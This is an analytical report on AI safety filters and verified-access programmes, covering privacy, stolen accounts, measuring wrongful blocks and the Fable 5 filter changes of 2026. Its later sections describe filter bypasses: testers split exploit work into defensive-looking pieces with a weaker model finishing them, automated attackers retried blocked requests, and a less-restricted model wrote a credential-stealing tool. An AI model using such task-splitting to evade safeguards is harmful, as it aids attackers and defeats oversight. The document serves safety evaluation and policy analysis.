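Smaller organisations may also benefit through their suppliers. According to Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and managed services. A hospital that buys one of these products or services gets some of the benefit without applying for access itself.

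Researchers outside the United States have had less access. At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. The Nigerian researcher working on a Lassa vaccine could join OpenAI's life sciences programme only through an institution that already has a contract with the company.

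People whose need is personal have no document to submit that proves it. A passport would confirm a tenant's identity, but not that the landlord changed the locks illegally. An abuse survivor may also have good reason not to give a company their face and legal name. A clinic could ask the model the survivor's questions instead. Anthropic already has rules for a similar arrangement in security work, called a managed service, in which a firm's staff use the model on a customer's behalf and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. A clinic that searches clients' phones for spyware does something close to this, and could plausibly apply.

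### Privacy

Verified users may have to let the provider keep their data, as well as giving it a copy of their passport. Anthropic requires everyone in its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. OpenAI's approval doesn't include an agreement not to store data, which it handles separately. An incident responder's data may include a client's passwords and the details of a break-in that the client hasn't made public.

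Developers have a good reason to want the data, because verification happens once, before the work starts, and a developer that stores nothing has little chance of noticing if a verified user later attacks someone. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that permissive models may come with limits on uses the company can't see, particularly through other companies' platforms.

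As a compromise, Anthropic proposes keeping the stored conversations in cloud systems that the customer controls. Automated monitoring would still run, but by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. This protects clients' secrets better, but it lets a dishonest organisation review itself. It is also designed for organisations, so it offers little to an independent researcher who has submitted a passport and a selfie.

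### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it can give access to a less restricted model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, complied with a request to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can let someone into another person's accounts. OpenAI's other versions refused. An attacker who can't pass verification might steal or buy the account of someone who has.

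The credential stays informative only if accounts are hard to steal. In the worked example, if theft raised the share of attackers who get in from 1% to 10%, the odds that a verified account is hostile would rise from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 8,000. A developer that considers a missed attack 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block should then stop answering verified users too.

Some sign-in requirements make accounts harder to steal but don't show whether a user is honest. A hardware key costs an attacker no more than a defender, so it doesn't help tell them apart, but it makes taking over someone else's account much harder. For individuals in Daybreak, OpenAI also turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by text message. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods for its lowest tier. An Anthropic risk report describes an earlier arrangement in which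 staff vetted each exempted user by hand and outside contractors watched black markets for leaked credentials.

These protections also burden honest users. An individual who loses every sign-in method and starts recovery with a saved key must wait 48 hours, which is a long time during a break-in. Anyone who has also lost their recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

Account security doesn't help when the verified person is the attacker. This problem matters most in biology, where the users who worried Anthropic were working scientists. If half of the attackers capable of making a weapon could pass a check of their qualifications, passing would lower the odds that a user is hostile by a factor of only 1.6. Checking the institution may be more informative, because a colleague or a biosafety committee might notice a suspicious project. That favours OpenAI's approach of admitting institutions,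 although this approach excludes scientists who don't work at one.

An honest user's software can cause harm too. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry added risks from misalignment, where a model might pursue something its user didn't intend. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and specify which systems they may access. Goller similarly argues that the controls on an agent's actions have to be in the user's own infrastructure. Illumio sells such controls, but the argument holds regardless, because checking a user's identity can't restrain a program that exceeds its instructions.

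### Companies deciding who is legitimate

Verification makes a private company the judge of who counts as a defender. But OpenAI wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use clear, objective criteria and increasingly automate how it applies them.

An identity check can meet that standard, but the rest of the process doesn't. OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion and probably favours well-known firms. If an individual fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may never learn whether the problem was a blurred photograph or a judgement about their work. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and advises them to provide stronger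 evidence. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Relying on outside credentials leaves less of the judgement to the developer. When Anthropic accepts a firm's CREST accreditation, it relies on CREST, which sells no AI models, to judge whether the firm is competent. The developer still chooses which bodies to trust. Capable testers are at a disadvantage in countries where few firms hold such accreditations.

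Governments could take over more of the decision, and the US government already helps review applications for Specialized Access. Unlike a company, it answers to voters, but only those in one country. Verification also makes it easier for a government to exclude foreigners. If Anthropic had kept passport records for every user in June, it could have suspended Fable 5 only for foreigners instead of for everyone.

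## Correcting the filter after release

Most users will never go through verification, so the filter has to classify them by what they write, and it will sometimes be wrong. The developer can correct the filter after release but has to find its mistakes first. The logs record every block, but not which of the blocked users were legitimate.

### Why wrongful blocks stay hidden

A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay their loans, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. They studied bail, where no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

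The problem is worse for safety filters. When a filter refuses to explain a persistence mechanism, the incident responder and the intruder may both look elsewhere, so their records are identical. Allowed requests rarely get a label either, because attackers don't report how they used an answer. If the developer then retrains the filter on its own past decisions and treats every blocked request as harmful, the new version will learn the old mistakes. Fallback leaves slightly more evidence than refusal because the conversation continues, and a later message may make the user's purpose clearer.

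Complaints give the developer only a partial picture of whom the filter wrongly blocks. Suppose that in a month it wrongly blocks 6,000 requests from programmers, 3,000 from incident responders and 1,000 from people in personal emergencies, such as the locked-out tenant. If programmers complain about 1% of their blocks, responders about 5% and people in emergencies about 0.1%, the developer receives 60, 150 and 1 complaints respectively. People in emergencies had a tenth of the wrongful blocks but sent only one of the 211 complaints. If half of the responders then give up on the product, their complaints fall to 75 the next month, and the filter seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

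Users also can't complain about a block they don't know about. AI researchers were in this position for the first days of Fable 5, until Anthropic announced the visible fallback that Willison recorded.

### Reviewing a random sample of blocks

A developer can draw a random sample of blocked requests and ask practitioners to judge them without seeing the classifier's score. Suppose a service blocks 100,000 requests a month and practitioners review 400. They judge 320 to be legitimate and 20 harmful, and can't tell about the other 60. Between 80% and 95% of the sample was therefore wrongly blocked. Sampling error could shift either figure by up to about four percentage points, so the unclear cases add more uncertainty, and reviewing more requests won't resolve them.

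A simple random sample also tends to miss rare groups. If tenants account for one block in 1,000, a sample of 400 has a two-in-three chance of containing none of their blocks. The developer can sample small groups more heavily and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 blocks seem to come from incident responders. Specialists review 200 of those and find 160 wrongful blocks, then review 200 of the other 98,000 and find 100. Each reviewed responder block represents 10 blocks and each of the others represents 490, so the estimated number of wrongful blocks is 1,600 + 49,000 = 50,600, or about 51% of all blocks. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 260 out of 400, or 65%.

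The main risk is to privacy, because reviewers read messages that people sent in confidence. Review also requires the developer to have kept the messages. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis for corporate customers, lists 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic as mandatory, which would give Anthropic about a month to review a block. But since September, eligible businesses have been able to use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. They will later move to storage they control and review themselves, so Anthropic may have to rely on hospitals and banks to audit their own blocks.

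### Appeals with deadlines

An appeal lets the blocked user supply facts that the filter didn't have. It also gives the developer a label, although a biased one. The service in the earlier example makes 5,000 wrongful blocks and 95 correct ones a day. If 2% of the honest users and half of the attackers appeal, attackers send about 48 of the 148 appeals. That is nearly a third of the appeals, but attackers account for under 2% of the blocks, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of blocks that were wrong.

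Reviewers have to decide an appeal while the user still needs the answer, which for an incident responder may mean within hours. But reviewers hurried by a deadline may approve or reject nearly everything. The developer also has to decide what happens when a deadline passes. Lifting the block by default might be reasonable for a coding question, but it would let anyone with a dangerous virology question get an answer by flooding the queue with appeals so that reviewers miss the deadline.

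Attackers can learn from successful appeals which stories work. To limit this, reviewers can release the answer without explaining which detail persuaded them.

Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* is a short form from April 2026 for users who run into cybersecurity blocks on work they consider legitimate. They can use it to apply for adjusted safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program. The form gives no deadline, though the programme has since set a two-day target for its lowest tier. Approval helps the applicant but doesn't change the filter, so the next responder without approval will run into the same block.

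Anthropic also accepts reports of individual mistakes, but its August and September posts on loosening the filters don't give the number of reports or the share it upheld. With those figures and the median time to a decision, outsiders could judge whether reporting a mistake is worth the trouble.

### Tracking block rates by group

To track a group's block rate after each change, the developer has to know who belongs to the group, but guessing a person's profession or medical condition from their messages is intrusive. For some professions, the developer can use verified users instead, because it already knows what they do. It can run the public filter on their requests without blocking any and count how many the filter would have blocked.

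Verified responders mostly work for established organisations, so their questions may differ from a student's or a freelancer's. They may also write more freely because they expect an answer. People in personal emergencies have no credentials to verify, so the developer would have to track topics, such as locks or spyware, instead of people.

The developer should also track how many people in each group keep using the product. If a group's block rate falls because the people blocked most often have left, the filter has not improved.

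### Trying a looser filter on some of the traffic

None of these methods shows what blocked users would have done with an answer. To find out, the developer has to answer some of them. It can apply a looser filter to a random 1% of users and watch what those users do next, much as a bank might lend to a few applicants it would normally reject.

A trial of a looser filter should select accounts at random, not individual requests. If each request had a 1% chance of being checked by the looser filter, an attacker who sent the same request 300 times would have a 95% chance of reaching that filter at least once. Attackers can also open many accounts, so the trial should include only accounts that existed before it began.

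Suppose the service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The current filter misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate ones, while a looser one misses 20% and wrongly blocks 0.01%. Trying the looser filter on 1% of traffic for 30 days would cover three million requests, about 30 of them harmful. It would prevent about 1,200 wrongful blocks and let through four or five more harmful requests. Leaving aside the value of what the developer learns, the trial would do more harm than good if missing a harmful request did more than about 270 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

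The results would also predictably make loosening the filter look safer than it is, because the developer would see the drop in blocks within days but might never find out about the extra attacks. Even if the developer found all of them, there would be too few to measure the missed-attack rate well.

A safer alternative is to run the looser filter in the background, keep using the current one to decide what to block, and have experts read the requests that the two filters classify differently. This shows which requests the change would allow, but not what users would do with the answers. For dangerous biology, where one missed attack could be catastrophic, a developer perhaps should not go on to run a live trial. A live trial is easier to justify for routine coding.

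### Fable 5 from June to November

Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models four times in the five months after launch. These are the company's own descriptions of the effects:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak found in testing |
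| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a tighter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding and debugging flagged, no figure given | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier "would still generally trigger", no figure given |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 has new cybersecurity safeguards and may look for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Resistance to attack comparable to Fable 5's |
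| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Safeguards described as equally strong |

The 5% in the June row, which The Hacker News (2026) and others reported, counts every fallback, including real attacks and requests that the policy was meant to stop, so it isn't a rate of wrongful blocks. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it aimed to reduce false positives later. The near-total block on biology lasted 59 days, though the model was unavailable for 19 of them.

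The July change had the opposite effect. Anthropic didn't say how much more often the new classifier would interrupt ordinary programmers, which makes the September figure harder to interpret.

### What fell by 85% in August

Anthropic originally described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks in its own testing, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as a cut in biology blocks. In its September post, Anthropic applied the same number to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different measure. Whichever description is right, a molecular biologist could have seen almost no change because the filter still blocked dual-use research.

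Total fallbacks across all subjects fell by roughly 67% on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and by 7% on its developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in both places and nothing else changed, biology must have caused about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai (67 divided by 85) and about 8% on the developer platform. That is plausible, since people bring health questions to a chat service and developers mostly build software.

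A developer who had been getting 100 fallbacks a month would therefore still get about 93 on average. But the 7% reduction is an average across different users, so a hospital running a diagnostic tool on the same platform might have seen most of its fallbacks disappear.

The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A virologist whom the filter blocked as often as before may have been getting better answers, which a count of blocks doesn't measure.

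### What fell by 60% in September

The introduction to Anthropic's September post reports 60% fewer false positives, but the detailed section reports an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An intervention can be correct, so the two figures would match only if correct and mistaken interventions fell at the same rate or nearly all interventions were mistakes.

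Part of the fall came from a policy change that allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose 40 out of 100 interventions had been for such searches. Allowing them would remove those 40, so the filter would have to avoid only 20 of the other 60, or a third, to reach a 60% reduction. Anthropic hasn't published the real split.

The average number of interventions per session can also hide how many people the filter interrupts. If ten sessions have 60 interventions each and 400 sessions have one each, fixing the ten bad sessions cuts the average by 60%, but 400 of the 410 affected users notice no difference.

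The baseline for the 60% cut is uncertain too. The September post compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the tighter July version. If the July classifier had raised interventions to two and a half times their June level, a 60% cut would only have returned them to that level. According to the system card, there should be significantly fewer false positives than at launch, but its text gives no percentage.

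There is better evidence that accuracy improved for some defenders. Anthropic took cybersecurity conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's. The test included work such as incident response and patching, which the July policy already classed as benign, so the policy change can't easily explain the whole improvement.

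Using traffic from older models also reduces the selective labels problem, because their lighter filters let through conversations that Fable 5 would have interrupted. But the language model classified purpose from the text, so it would have labeled a well-disguised attacker as a defender.

The September figure covers cybersecurity interventions per session in one product. The November figure, the 55% fall that Pogorelec reports for Fable 5.2, covers blocked requests. The two therefore can't be combined into a total reduction in blocks.

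### What Anthropic published about missed attacks

The September system card, which has the fullest evidence, reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a fixed set of harmful cybersecurity examples. Such a test would show if a later version did much worse on those examples, but not if it became weaker against harder attacks.

Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards, which could call Fable up to 400 times per task. The attacker was told when the filter blocked it and could go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had.

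Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, but never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 gave little extra help, but the method shows how an attacker can get past a filter even when each of its decisions follows the policy.

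The security firm Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, which got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. With 100 questions, the true success rate on the harmful ones could still be about 3%. In a separate test, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count these as failures, because its policy now permits both. In June, a bypass that produced similar behaviour had led to the model's suspension. A looser policy can therefore reduce the number of attacks counted as missed, as well as false positives.

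The filter is also only one layer of protection, and the model behind it changes with each release. Without the classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful replies to about 3.1% of a broad set of harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 to about 5.3%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and with the Claude.ai system prompt both rates were about 0.5%. Developers who write their own system prompts can't assume the same protection. Even if the classifier misses no more attacks than before, the model may now comply with more of the ones it misses.

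Those results all come from tests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second detector, from Anthropic, for live traffic. After each reply, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety, name any type of harm and assign a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

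Since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. This is evidence that misses occur, but not of how many remain, because the method was benchmarked against another classifier, and an attack that fooled both would not appear in the results. The 1% false-positive rate also produces about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is why the priority score matters.

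### Signs that a correction has gone wrong

A fall in blocks can mean that the filter got better, that the developer allowed more, or that either honest users or attackers left. Reviewing blocks from before and after the change helps distinguish these causes. Suppose the service with 5,000 wrongful and 95 correct blocks a day cuts its total by 60%, to 2,038. If all the blocks it removed were wrongful, 4.7% of the remaining blocks are correct. If it cut both kinds by the same proportion, the share stays at 1.9%, and the filter stops 38 attacks a day instead of 95. In a sample of 400 blocks, reviewers would expect to find about 19 attacks in the first case and seven or eight in the second, provided they could recognise them.

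The filter may have become too loose if a second detector finds more misuse in conversations that the filter allowed, or if testers need fewer attempts to get past it. Another warning sign is a surge of new accounts asking about a subject soon after the developer allows it, especially if the developer later bans many of those accounts. A rise in detected misuse can also mean detection improved, so the developer should run the same detector on stored conversations from before the filter changed.

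Excessive strictness is harder to detect. Users may reword and resend harmless requests, or choose the weaker model to avoid being switched to it. In a product that offers both models, if blocks fall while more security professionals use the weaker one, that suggests they have stopped trying the stronger one. Outside tests can catch some excessive strictness, though *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time.

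Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity filter within 19 days of the government's order in June, and took another 62 days to release the looser version. An urgent fix for a serious attack should be faster than a careful loosening. But if every publicised bypass adds a restriction within weeks and each restriction takes months to remove, the filter will grow stricter even when most of the bypasses gave attackers nothing new. A developer can guard against this by setting a review date for each emergency restriction and lifting the restriction unless the evidence still supports it.
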